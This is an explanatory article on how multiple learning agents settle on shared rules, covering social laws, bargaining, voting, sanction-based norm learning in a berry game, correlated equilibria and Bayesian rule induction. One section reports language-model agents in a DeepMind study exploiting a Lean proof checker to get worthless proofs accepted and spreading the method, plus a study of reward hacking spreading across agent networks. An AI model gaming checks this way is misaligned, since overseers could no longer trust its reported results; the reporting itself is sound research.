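# How many learning agents come to share a rule: cooperative AI compared with bargaining and social choice

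## Three ways for many agents to settle on one rule

Cooperative AI is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how agents, whether people, machines or organisations, can improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named the field and set out an agenda for it, part of which concerns rules. Self-driving cars from rival manufacturers need a common rule about who yields at a junction, and programs that share a pool of water or computing time need a limit on how much each may take. No single party owns all of these agents, so no one can write the same rule into every one.

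Learning agents can reach a common rule in three ways. They can learn it from one another by trying things and seeing how the others respond. They can bargain over it. Or a procedure such as a vote can turn their preferences into one rule for all. These methods require different information and can lead the same agents to different rules.

### The basic vocabulary

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour with experience. Reinforcement learners do this by adjusting their parameters, the internal numbers that determine how they act, to collect more reward. An agent built on a large language model usually keeps its parameters fixed while it runs and adapts using its memory or the information in its context. The Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum unit *Cooperative Agents* distinguishes static agents, whose training ends before deployment, from agents that keep learning afterwards.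 A static language-model agent can still change its behaviour between rounds because its context includes a record of earlier rounds.

A shared rule is a prohibition or obligation that the agents follow and expect one another to follow. ("Shared imperative" would mean the same thing. Neither phrase is an established technical term.)

Whether agents need such a rule, and how hard it is to get one, depends on their interests. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises everyone's. Under pure conflict, one agent's gain is always another's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive setting. Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. The overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes contain some common interest. Yet their citation analysis found that around 10 to 15 per cent of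 multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting in which each agent gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5.

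In game theory, a Nash equilibrium (or just equilibrium) is a set of behaviours from which no agent gains by deviating alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium, but both agents would do better under mutual cooperation, which is Pareto-optimal but not an equilibrium.

The same distinction separates two kinds of shared rule. A convention is a regularity that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on the left. It needs no punishment, because an agent that breaks it alone mostly hurts itself. A norm is a shared rule backed by approval, disapproval or sanctions, where a sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for breaking it. In the dilemma above, a sanction of more than 0.5 on every defector would be enough, because a lone defector would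 then get less than the 1 it would get by cooperating.

### One team reward or many objectives

A designer who trains every agent can avoid the need for agreement by giving them all the same reward. In the usual formal model of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, which *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows, each agent sees only its own observation and picks an action from its own policy. The actions together determine the next state and a single shared reward, r. The measure of success is the expected discounted sum of that reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agents can still fail to coordinate, because each sees only part of the situation and its partners keep changing as they learn. But they have nothing to bargain about, since no agent can gain at another's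 expense when they all share one reward.

Matters are different when each agent has a reward function of its own. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, drew this line among negotiating programs. Some researchers used negotiation to share out tasks inside a system that had one global utility to maximise. Zlotkin and Rosenschein were interested in agents that serve distinct parties, each with its own utility function, where no global utility plays any part in the design. This changed their standard for a good agreement. An agent of this kind will not in general accept less for itself just to raise the group's total, so they made Pareto-optimality the main test of efficiency and used the total only to choose among the deals that pass it. (Any deal with the highest possible total is Pareto-optimal, but many Pareto-optimal deals do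 not have the highest total.)

Dafoe and colleagues also take the agents' fundamental preferences as given when they define cooperative AI. They call the resulting problem "horizontal" coordination, meaning coordination among several principals, the parties on whose behalf agents act. They contrast it with the "vertical" problem of making one machine do what one human intends. By that definition, retraining all the agents until they have the same preferences would remove the problem that the field sets out to study.

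### The 2020 framing of cooperative AI

The 2020 agenda lists four capabilities that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Small games show why each is needed when the ones before it are not enough.

First, understanding each other's preferences can help agents coordinate. Two researchers each choose a problem to work on. One strictly prefers problem C, and the other is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know the other's preference, they may end up working apart, which leaves both worse off. Knowing the payoffs lets the flexible researcher choose C too.

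In the Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 1 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare earns 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. Both know these payoffs, but that doesn't settle what they will do, because "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are each an equilibrium. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either expects −0.1 from the stag and so chooses the hare. Communication helps because if one hunter announces "stag" and the partner believes it, the partner will hunt the stag too, and the announcer then earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by going for a hare.

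In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a clear announcement does not help, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other says. But if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating. Agents that cannot make such commitments unaided need institutions, a word that Dafoe and colleagues use broadly for sets of rules that structure behaviour, from a driving convention to a constitution. In game-theoretic terms, an institution can pick out one equilibrium among several or change the game itself, for instance by altering the payoffs.

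Learned norms, bargaining and voting belong to this fourth heading. Norms and bargaining come under decentralised institutions, in which no trusted central authority decides for the group. Voting comes under centralised institutions, as part of social choice theory, the study of how to turn many individual preferences into one collective decision. Mechanism design sits alongside social choice theory and looks for procedures that give self-interested agents good reason to report their preferences truthfully. Bargaining has been part of the field from the outset. In the announcement of the field's 2020 workshop, which the Cooperative AI Foundation hosts, the fourth capability is "devising and negotiating suitable bargains and institutions".

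The boundary between the two headings is not sharp, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge with an example from file-sharing. Users may begin with an informal norm of refusing to share with people who do not share. Later the network's operators can build much the same rule into the software, so that the software rather than the users enforces it, by slowing down the service for free riders.

Dafoe and colleagues also point out that reaching a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than staying in one. Agents that already cooperate have experienced the benefits, but those that don't must imagine the better arrangement or find it by chance. Explaining how a rule survives therefore doesn't explain how the agents came to adopt it.

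### Laws from a designer, and why agents might break them

In an older approach, a designer chooses the rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a plan at Stanford to fill a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, with different members of the department programming them. A single programmer in charge of every robot would have to foresee all their interactions, and might have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Robots under no rules at all would have to appeal to a central controller, or negotiate, at every near-collision. Between these extremes, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed the social law, a restriction on what the robots may do, which the designers fix in advance and every programmer obeys. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

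Under the crudest traffic law, all the robots follow one long snaking loop through an n × n grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel round the whole grid, on the order of n² steps, to reach a nearby spot. A looser law, for robots that can sense others one square away, lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid and lets each robot plan a nearly optimal path. Each law comes with a proof that assumes every programmer obeys it.

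The main objection was to this assumption. Zlotkin and Rosenschein pointed out that agents in the social-law approach follow the laws because someone designed them to, not because they benefit individually. Obedience may therefore be unstable, since an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else keeps. Tennenholtz largely conceded the point in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), writing that the theory had neglected stability and that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. He then defined stable social laws for cautious agents, which try to maximize their worst possible payoff. Under a stable law, such an agent gains nothing by breaking the law if the other agent obeys it. He proved that some situations have a stable law but no stable convention, where a convention is a law that permits each agent exactly one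 course of action. He also found that some situations have no stable law.

Designers can also repair a social law by punishing agents that break it. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a warehouse whose laws work well until a new designer adds a robot that saves time by not returning its tools, which causes other robots' tasks to fail. The original designer cannot reprogram this robot, but can build some of the warehouse's own robots to punish deviation. If the new designer knows this and the punishment is well designed, breaking the law is no longer rational. The social law has then become a norm, though its content and enforcement still come from a designer.

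Thirty years on, *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still counts it among the paradoxes of the field that a self-interested agent should obey a law that lowers its returns. In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to worlds with chance events and numerical rewards, and again assume obedience. For each agent i, they calculate Eᵢ, the reward it could expect if it planned as though it were alone, and α, the fraction of that reward it is sure to keep when all the agents plan this way under the law. The law therefore guarantees the agent α·Eᵢ. In their smallest example, two agents want to swap opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid. Without a law, neither can guarantee itself more than 0, since the other might collide with it. A law that everyone moves clockwise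 gives each agent 1, and so does a law that everyone moves counter-clockwise.

No agent in that grid has reason to prefer one direction to the other. Fernandez and colleagues note that this is not true in general, since each agent would like the law that makes its own α·Eᵢ largest. They leave the choice of law to a "legislator" and questions of fairness and welfare to future work, but agents with separate owners may have no legislator.

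### Three agents and two rules

In a small example, three agents must each follow rule A or rule B, and each earns 0 unless all three follow the same rule.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| All follow B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| No common rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules are equilibria, because an agent that switches alone drops to 0. Both are also Pareto-optimal, because agents 1 and 2 get less under B and agent 3 gets less under A. A designer who set the team reward to the sum of the three payoffs would be indifferent between the rules, since the sum is 9 under both.

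Suppose first that the agents learn by trial and error, and that at the start each follows A with the same probability q, independently of the others. Agents 1 and 2 then each expect 4q² from following A and 3(1 − q)² from following B, so A is better for them when q is above about 0.46. Agent 3 expects q² from A and 3(1 − q)² from B, so A is better for it only when q is above about 0.63. All three therefore move towards A if q starts at 0.7 and towards B if it starts at 0.4. Between the two thresholds, agents 1 and 2 move towards A while agent 3 moves towards B, and the result depends on which side shifts sooner. A group of four could even stay split permanently, because when two agents follow each rule, no single switch produces agreement and so no agent gains by switching.

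A stubborn agent can exploit this. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together but disagree about the composer. If one only ever goes to Stravinsky, the other, who learns from experience, never receives a reward for choosing Bach and so learns to choose Stravinsky. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behaviour to influence what the other agent learns. Any of the three agents could do the same. If agent 3 follows B in every round, nobody ever earns anything from A, and agent 1 could likewise lead the learners to A by always following it. The process doesn't favour the more equal rule or the more popular one.

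If the agents vote, A wins by two to one, because agents 1 and 2 rank A above B and agent 3 ranks B above A. The ballots show these rankings but not how much each agent stands to lose. Agent 3 would lose two-thirds of its payoff under A, while agents 1 and 2 would each lose only a quarter under B.

Bargaining can take those amounts into account. A well-known solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash selects the deal with the largest product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. With a disagreement point of 0 for everyone, the product is 27 for B and 16 for A, so the solution selects B. But the result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If agents 1 and 2 could each get 2.5 without a deal, the products would be 2.25 for A and 0.75 for B, so the solution would select A.

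| Route | Input | Who picks the rule | What keeps agents to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Repeated encounters, and each agent's own payoffs from them | No one; starting behaviour and speed of learning decide | Self-interest for a convention, sanctions for a norm | A or B |
| Bargaining | Every agent's payoff from each rule and from no deal | The agents, by mutual consent | Self-interest, or a binding contract | B |
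| Voting | A list of candidate rules and each agent's ranking of them | The majority, under a procedure already in place | Self-interest, or some authority that enforces the result | A |

In the example, each rule is already a convention, so the agents have a self-interested reason to follow whichever one they reach, by any of the three routes. This changes if agent 3 can earn 2 by going its own way, whatever the others do. It would then earn less under rule A, the majority's choice, than by leaving, and the vote by itself gives it no reason to stay. Under rule B it would still earn 3. To keep agent 3 under rule A, the other two would have to threaten a sanction of more than 1 for leaving, compensate it by more than 1 for staying, or hold it to a contract that it signed before it knew how the vote would go.

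## Learning a rule from public punishment

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse, a designer programmed the robots that punish rule-breakers to recognise an offence. The reinforcement learners in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) start without that information. Each agent sees who punishes whom across the whole group, learns to predict which behaviour will draw punishment, and earns a bonus for punishing that behaviour too.

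The agents need only a public record of punishments, so their rewards and policies can stay private. This suits agents with different owners, since a company may treat its reward function as a trade secret or may have built it from its users' private data. Human drivers can't broadcast their rewards, but they can punish other drivers by honking, so a self-driving car could learn a new city's driving customs from a shared database of honks.

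### The berry game

One of the two test environments, Allelopathic Harvest, comes from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), which studies whether agents with different tastes can settle on a convention through habit alone. In this game, 24 agents move around a grid and eat berries of five colours. A ripe berry is worth 2 to an agent if it is the agent's favourite colour and 1 otherwise. Agents can also recolour unripe berries, which is called planting, but this takes time they could spend eating.

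The more berries share a colour, the faster that colour ripens, so a field of a single colour feeds everyone best. Each single-colour field is an equilibrium and Pareto-optimal, but agents with different favourites disagree about which colour it should be. The agents know none of this at the start. Each has its own neural network and slowly adjusts its estimates of what its actions are worth, without planning ahead. (This is what "model-free" means.)

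When the field began all yellow, agents with four different favourites soon learned not to recolour it, and they ate about as many berries as the game allows. Reaching a field of one colour from an even mix was much harder, and agents stopped well short even when all 24 had the same favourite. Once about 58 per cent of the berries were one colour, an agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others, which is the free-rider problem. Four groups of six with different favourites also had a start-up problem, because no group could be confident that its planting would establish its colour, and the groups competed to recolour the same berries. Their returns were the lowest of any setting.

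In a longer experiment with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group at first planted berries of its own favourite colour. The blue group later switched to red, the favourite of the group of 11, and the yellow group eventually did the same, although a red berry was worth only half as much to them as one of their favourite colour. Agents that learn only from their own rewards can therefore come to support a convention they wouldn't have chosen.

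Group size and strength of preference both mattered. When Köster and colleagues set 16 agents against 8, the smaller group could shift the field towards its own colour if its members earned enough from that colour. A majority vote would have counted only the size of each group. Groups whose members all cared equally were more successful than groups with a few especially keen members. Köster and colleagues had expected the uneven groups to do well, because their keenest members might start the planting and draw in the rest.

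The agents in this game could already zap one another with a beam that temporarily removed the target. But nothing in an agent's reward encouraged it to punish the same behaviour that others punished.

### How the agent learns what to punish

Vinitsky and colleagues used a smaller version of the game, with 16 agents and three colours. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and none prefers blue. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is probably a free rider. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. If the target is zapped again while the mark lasts, it loses 10 points, as many as it earns by eating five berries of its preferred colour, and is removed from the game for 25 steps.

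Learning starts with a public record. Whenever agent i could zap agent j, the game adds an entry (i, j, c, z) to the record and sends it to every agent. Here c is what i can see at that moment, and z is 1 if i zaps j and 0 if it doesn't. Zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval, whatever i's reason.

Each agent then trains a classifier, a second neural network that takes the scene c and outputs Ψ(c), the probability that the group would disapprove. Training minimises the usual error measure for yes-or-no predictions, the average of −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)). Since zaps are rare, each training batch contains 32 zaps and 1,024 occasions when an agent chose not to zap, with the two kinds of event weighted equally.

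The classifier affects behaviour through a bonus that the agent adds to its ordinary reward:

| What the agent does | Classifier's output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps | Ψ(c) is 0.5 or more | +α |
| Zaps | Ψ(c) is below 0.5 | −β |
| Doesn't zap | Any | 0 |

In the main experiments β was twice α, so an agent lost more by punishing against the group's pattern than it gained by punishing in line with it. The bonus applies only to punishing others. An agent complies with the rule itself to avoid being hit by the beam.

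An example shows why this can bring a group to one rule. Suppose red and green planters come into range equally often, and agents happen to zap the green ones 4 per cent of the time and the red ones 2 per cent of the time. Both rates are low, but green planters make up two-thirds of the zapped agents and just under half of the others. If the zapped and unzapped cases get equal total weight, the best estimate of Ψ is about 0.57 for green and 0.40 for red. Only green crosses the threshold, so every agent now earns α for zapping a green planter and loses β for zapping a red one.

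The gap in punishment between planting green and planting red then widens, and more agents plant red. Because all the classifiers train on the same record, they tend to pick out the same colour. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It can help with both problems in the berry game, since zapping grey agents discourages free-riding and zapping agents who plant one colour gets the rest to work towards another.

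Agents also zap one another to get at berries, so the classifiers may at first have learned a simple rule that isn't about planting, such as "zap an agent that might compete with you over a visible berry".

### Results in two games

The second environment, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has the same structure. Agents eat apples, which grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. The comparison agents in both games used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C, without the bonus for punishing in line with a classifier.

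In 20 runs of the berry game with the new agents, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, compared with a third under an even split. The new agents also earned more in total than the comparison agents. This total includes the penalties from being zapped but excludes the bonuses for zapping, so it measures how the rule affected the group's earnings in apples and berries. In 10 runs of the cleaning game, the new agents concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more.

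The improvement came from a change in which agents got zapped, not from less zapping. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game. Vinitsky and colleagues checked this by comparing how likely agents of each colour were to be hit. Switching from the dominant colour to free-riding, or to the second most common colour, tended to bring more punishment, which gave agents a reason to stay with the dominant colour. That fits the definition of a norm better than that of a convention, although in the berry game the faster ripening would keep some agents on the dominant colour even without punishment.

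In further tests in the cleaning game, when each agent learned only from zaps it saw itself, the group still beat the comparison agents but did less well than with a public record. Making α and β equal reduced the gains slightly.

The results depended heavily on when the classifier stopped learning. In the main experiments it stopped after 50 million steps, early in a run of several hundred million. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once a norm succeeds and nobody free-rides, the record contains no more examples of agents punishing free riders, so the classifier may forget that free riders are to be punished. Stopping the training early avoids this problem, but the group then cannot revise its idea of an offence when circumstances change.

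The design also depends on offences being visible. The classifier takes a single image as input, which is enough when an agent's colour shows what it last did. It would fail for a rule about promises, or for any other rule whose violations don't show in the image. It also outputs only a probability for each scene, whereas some other learning agents infer explicit prohibitions and obligations from what they observe.

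### Bad rules and pointless ones

The bandwagon amplifies whatever pattern appears first. In some runs the agents happened to plant blue early and punish free riders, and the group settled on a blue field. Moving to red would double the value of each berry for half the agents and leave the other half no worse off, so the blue field isn't Pareto-optimal. But an agent that starts planting red on its own achieves little, and the others may zap it.

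Vinitsky and colleagues accept that their agents might learn only harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games. They regard this as an advantage for modelling human societies, where bad norms are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* also says that many human norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular. For engineers who want a good rule, the risk of bad norms is a serious weakness, because the classifier can't learn from the record of punishments how much better off the agents would be under another rule.

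A pointless rule can be useful alongside a good one. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which some berries are poisonous, but the harm comes long after an agent eats them, so the agent has trouble learning which berry caused it. A taboo against the poisonous berries helps because other agents punish the eater at once. Surprisingly, the agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply when there was also a taboo against eating a harmless berry, and the group did better in the middle stages of learning.

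Köster and colleagues argue that such "silly rules" teach agents to enforce and obey rules in general. An agent that has learned to punish one taboo has learned much of what it needs to punish the other. The benefit is limited, because the agents learn faster but permanently give up a harmless food. There was no bandwagon in this experiment, since the experimenters decided what was taboo and the agents had to learn only enforcement and compliance. A silly rule helped because an important rule was already in place beside it, and the agents in the all-blue field had no such important rule.

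### Norms as correlated equilibria

Punishment is only one way a norm can help. Like the institutions in the 2020 agenda, a norm can change the payoffs or pick out one of several equilibria. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (2023) also draws this distinction. Zapping in the berry game does some of both, because it lowers the payoff from free-riding and favours one colour over the others.

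To explain how a norm can coordinate agents, Gintis argued in *Social norms as choreography* (2010) that a norm is better understood as the source of signals in a correlated equilibrium than as a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent receives a signal that recommends an action, and the signals may be linked, like the lights at a junction. No agent gains by ignoring its signal while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one agent's action carries no information about another's.

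Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, asked how agents might come to follow such signals without anyone arranging it. They treat norms as beliefs, or superstitions, about events that have no meaning of their own. An agent uses an event as a cue for what to do and what to expect of others, and these beliefs compete as traits do in evolution. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, restates this theory in the mathematics of reinforcement learning and works out when following a signal is rational.

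His example is the game of chicken, in which two cars approach a junction. With the standard numbers that he uses, one car's payoffs are:

| | Other car stops | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| This car stops | 3 | 1 |
| This car goes | 3.5 | 0 |

Without a signal, the cars can reach an equilibrium by each stopping at random two-thirds of the time, which earns each about 2.33 on average. Now suppose lights have three equally likely settings: both red, red for the first car only, and red for the second car only. When a car sees red, the other car also has red half the time. Stopping then earns it 2 on average and going earns 1.75, so it stops. When a car sees green, the other has red, so it goes and earns 3.5 instead of the 3 it would get by stopping. If both follow the lights, each earns 2.5 on average. Neither would gain by disobeying, so neither needs to punish the other.

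Both cars would earn more if both lights were red more often, because mutual stopping has the highest combined payoff. But the more often both are red, the more tempting it is to go on red. Let L be the extra reward for going when the other car stops, which is 0.5 here. If the lights are never both green, Puelma Touzel's condition for obeying a red light is that both are red at most 1/(1 + 2L) of the time. In this example the limit is half the time, at which each car earns 2.625. With L = 2, the limit falls to a fifth of the time. The signal can therefore secure less cooperation when the temptation is greater, but its advantage over random stopping grows. At L = 2, cars following the signal earn about 1.8 times as much as they would by stopping at random.

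Puelma Touzel then lets several norms compete in a large population. The share x of agents that follow a given norm changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the norm's average payoff and f̄ is the average over the whole population, so a norm spreads when its payoff is above average. When both lights are often red, the norm of obeying them takes over from nearly every starting point. When both lights are red less often, the opposite norm (go on red, stop on green) can also take over if enough agents follow it at the start. Its payoff is lower than that of obeying the lights, because both cars go and crash whenever both lights are red.

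The theory gives a reason why a population can get stuck with the worse of two norms, and that reason doesn't depend on how any particular neural network learns. It also shows that the purpose of punishment is to change the payoffs, as the zapping beam does. Without such a change, neither a signal nor an announcement can make cooperation rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The theory does not yet model the berry game, because it covers only two players at a time, includes no punishment, and takes its signals from a fixed source outside the population. In an appendix, Puelma Touzel sketches a version in which agents take their signals from what others did in the previous round, which is closer to learning from a public record. He hopes to combine the theory with experiments like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, but his paper contains no learning agents of that kind.

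### A stated rule among 100 language-model agents

Unlike the berry agents, which had to discover their rule, the agents Google DeepMind studied in 2026 had one from the start. According to *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), a report in the newspaper *Business Standard*, the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send private messages, report faults, and read a shared library of accepted proofs. The agents were told that proofs had to be mathematically genuine and that the system would reject attempts to get round the checks.

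The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them found a way to get worthless proofs accepted. Accepted proofs went into the library automatically, so other agents could read how the method worked, and some passed it on in messages. The method spread over roughly 27 minutes, and agents used it on all 34 remaining problems.

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit | about 9% |
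| Followed the rule at first, then used the exploit | about 5% |
| Objected or raised the alarm | about 24% |
| Remained unaware of the exploit | about 62% |

Of the agents that knew about the exploit, 24 objected to it and 14 used it. One agent found the exploit in the library after losing a hard problem, warned others, filed fault reports and eventually stopped working until the system was fixed. Another tested the exploit to confirm it, posted a warning on the public board, reported the fault and left the simulation. Others argued that agents that cheated should lose their credit, and proposed better checks.

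The researchers, who had not told the agents to do any of this, describe it as emergent whistleblowing and norm enforcement. "Emergent" fits the agents' response better than the rule, which was in every agent's instructions. Language models are also trained on a great deal of human writing in which people condemn cheating. "Enforcement" overstates what the agents could do. They could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty, and nobody was monitoring the fault reports in real time, so their objections had no consequences for the cheats.

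Some of the language-model agents followed the rule at first but later abandoned it. One reason was that each problem closed as soon as the system accepted a proof, so an honest agent could lose its problem to a faster one that cheated. Kumari reports that some agents, after seeing false proofs accepted, began to treat the automatic checks as the real rules in place of their instructions. The berry agents' classifiers work in much the same way, since they count any unpunished behaviour as approved.

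*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which also found that cheating can spread by example. Researchers built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that cheated in every round. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for agents with none. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Because the two problems gave such different results, neither this experiment nor DeepMind's should be taken to show a general rate of cheating.

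The same researchers found that agents sometimes cheated without having seen anyone else do it. When agents could see the work of six teammates who had been honest but unsuccessful, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none when there was no earlier work to see. This fits the pressure in the DeepMind study, where agents that worked honestly often lost the problem.

A stated rule has advantages over a learned one. Agents know it before anyone has broken it, and the designer can choose one that benefits the group, which the bandwagon can't guarantee. Objectors can also appeal to it. The agent that found false proofs in the library could recognise them as violations even though the system was rewarding them. An agent that relied only on a record of punishments would have found no sign that anything was wrong. But stating a rule doesn't ensure that breaking it will have consequences, and the same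 can be true of adopting one by vote.

Experiments with people suggest that punishment and messages work best together. In *Punish and Voice* (2013), participants played a game where they could contribute to a common fund or keep the money. Punishment raised contributions when participants combined it with messages stating the norm. The berry agents could punish but could not say what the punishment was for, and DeepMind's agents could only send messages.

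### Who pays for punishment

An agent that zaps a free rider loses time it could spend eating, while the whole group benefits. Suppose the agent loses berries worth 1 by zapping, and the extra planting this prompts is worth 0.3 to each of the 16 agents. The group gains 4.8 and loses 1, but the agent that zaps ends up 0.7 worse off. Each agent would therefore prefer that another do the punishing. Social scientists call this second-order free-riding, and it can undermine a norm that everyone wants.

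In Vinitsky and colleagues' design, the bonus α solves this problem. In the example, any α above 0.7 makes the zap worthwhile to the agent. But α is an internal motive added by the designer, and it provides no food. If the agents belonged to different companies, each company that added the bonus would be making its own agent spend time on punishments that mostly benefit its rivals' agents. A company that left the bonus out would still benefit from the orderly field, and its agent wouldn't lose time punishing others. The experiments don't test this, because they compare groups in which every agent has the bonus with groups in which none does. Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse avoids the difficulty only because one designer owns the punishing robots and wants the order they maintain.

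The group as a whole also loses time and points, because agents spend time zapping and their targets lose both. Vinitsky and colleagues describe the effort of maintaining a norm as a deadweight loss and say it may not be worthwhile in every application.

In the DeepMind study, the objectors bore most of the burden. They spent time checking other agents' proofs and writing warnings while the cheats claimed the remaining problems, and at least two of them stopped working altogether. Letting the agents block one another would have shifted some of the burden to the cheats, but it would also have let any agent, honest or not, get rid of a competitor. The berry agents use their beam this way when they zap one another over food.

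## Inferring explicit prohibitions and obligations from conduct

The berry agents had to see punishments to learn a rule. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn without them, inferring explicit rules such as "don't take apples from someone else's land" from what others do and refrain from doing. They can do this because each agent assumes that the group shares some set of rules, and that nearly everyone follows them while pursuing their own interests, though it doesn't know at the start what the rules are.

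The assumption that a rule binds everyone lets an agent treat everyone's conduct as evidence about it, whereas one person's tastes reveal little about a stranger's. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) tested whether people reason this way, using 200 American participants and two short stories, one about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and one about a pedestrian who drops some paper. Participants thought a rule less likely to exist once someone had broken it, and more likely again if an onlooker objected. Their average judgments closely matched the predictions of a model in which shared rules affect both what people want and what they do, with a correlation of 0.94. But each story had only two characters, and many participants were sure of the rule before anyone acted, so the study is weak evidence about how people learn an unfamiliar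 rule from a crowd.

### Candidate rules and how belief in them changes

Oldenburg and Tan start from a Markov game, the standard model of several agents that act at once, each with its own reward. They add two kinds of rules. A prohibition names an action and an effect it must not have, such as moving onto a square with an apple in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

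The setting is a small world of orchards beside a river. An apple is worth 1 to the agent that eats it. Apples grow back faster when other apples are left nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 candidate rules from these features, some sensible and some absurd ("don't move while facing east"). A learner initially gives each candidate a probability of 0.05.

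Bayes' rule then updates the learner's belief in each candidate after every observed action:

P′ = pP / (pP + q(1 − P))

Here P is the belief before the observation and P′ the belief after it, p is the probability of the observed action if the rule exists, and q is its probability if the rule doesn't exist. To find p, the learner works out what an agent that obeyed the rule would plan to do. It treats better plans as more likely but no action as impossible, so a single breach lowers belief in a rule without eliminating it. (Occasional breaches caused trouble for the basic version of an earlier method, in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), which also learns by watching agents comply.)

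Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent walking past a neighbour's apple leaves it alone 80 per cent of the time if there is a rule against taking it, and 40 per cent if there isn't. Each apple the agent leaves alone then doubles the odds that the rule exists, and each apple it takes cuts those odds to a third of their previous value.

| What the learner has seen | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
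| Nothing yet | 0.05 |
| 1 apple left alone | 0.10 |
| 5 left alone | 0.63 |
| 9 left alone | 0.96 |
| 9 left alone, then 1 taken | 0.90 |

Two simplifications keep the calculation manageable. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the rules for certain, so it doesn't have to infer what they believe. It also updates its belief in each candidate rule as though that were the only rule, because 68 candidates can be combined in almost 300 billion billion ways.

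The designer builds in a reason to obey, as with the bonus α in the berry game. When an agent plans, it counts breaking a prohibition it believes in as a loss of 1, the value of an apple. The experiments therefore test how agents find out what the rules are, but not why an agent with a different owner would follow them.

### A newcomer among experienced agents

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that were certain of five rules. The learner followed a rule once it assigned that rule a probability of 0.95. Over 13 runs of 300 steps each, it learned most of the five, whereas the model-free agents of Köster and colleagues needed millions of steps to learn their conventions. Much of this speed comes from the designers giving the learner an accurate model of how the world works and a list of candidate rules that includes the correct ones.

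The learner did worst on the rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples, and its final belief in that rule averaged only 0.4. Farmers had to chase their cleaners around the map to pay them and often failed, and the learner mistook this difficulty for the absence of a rule.

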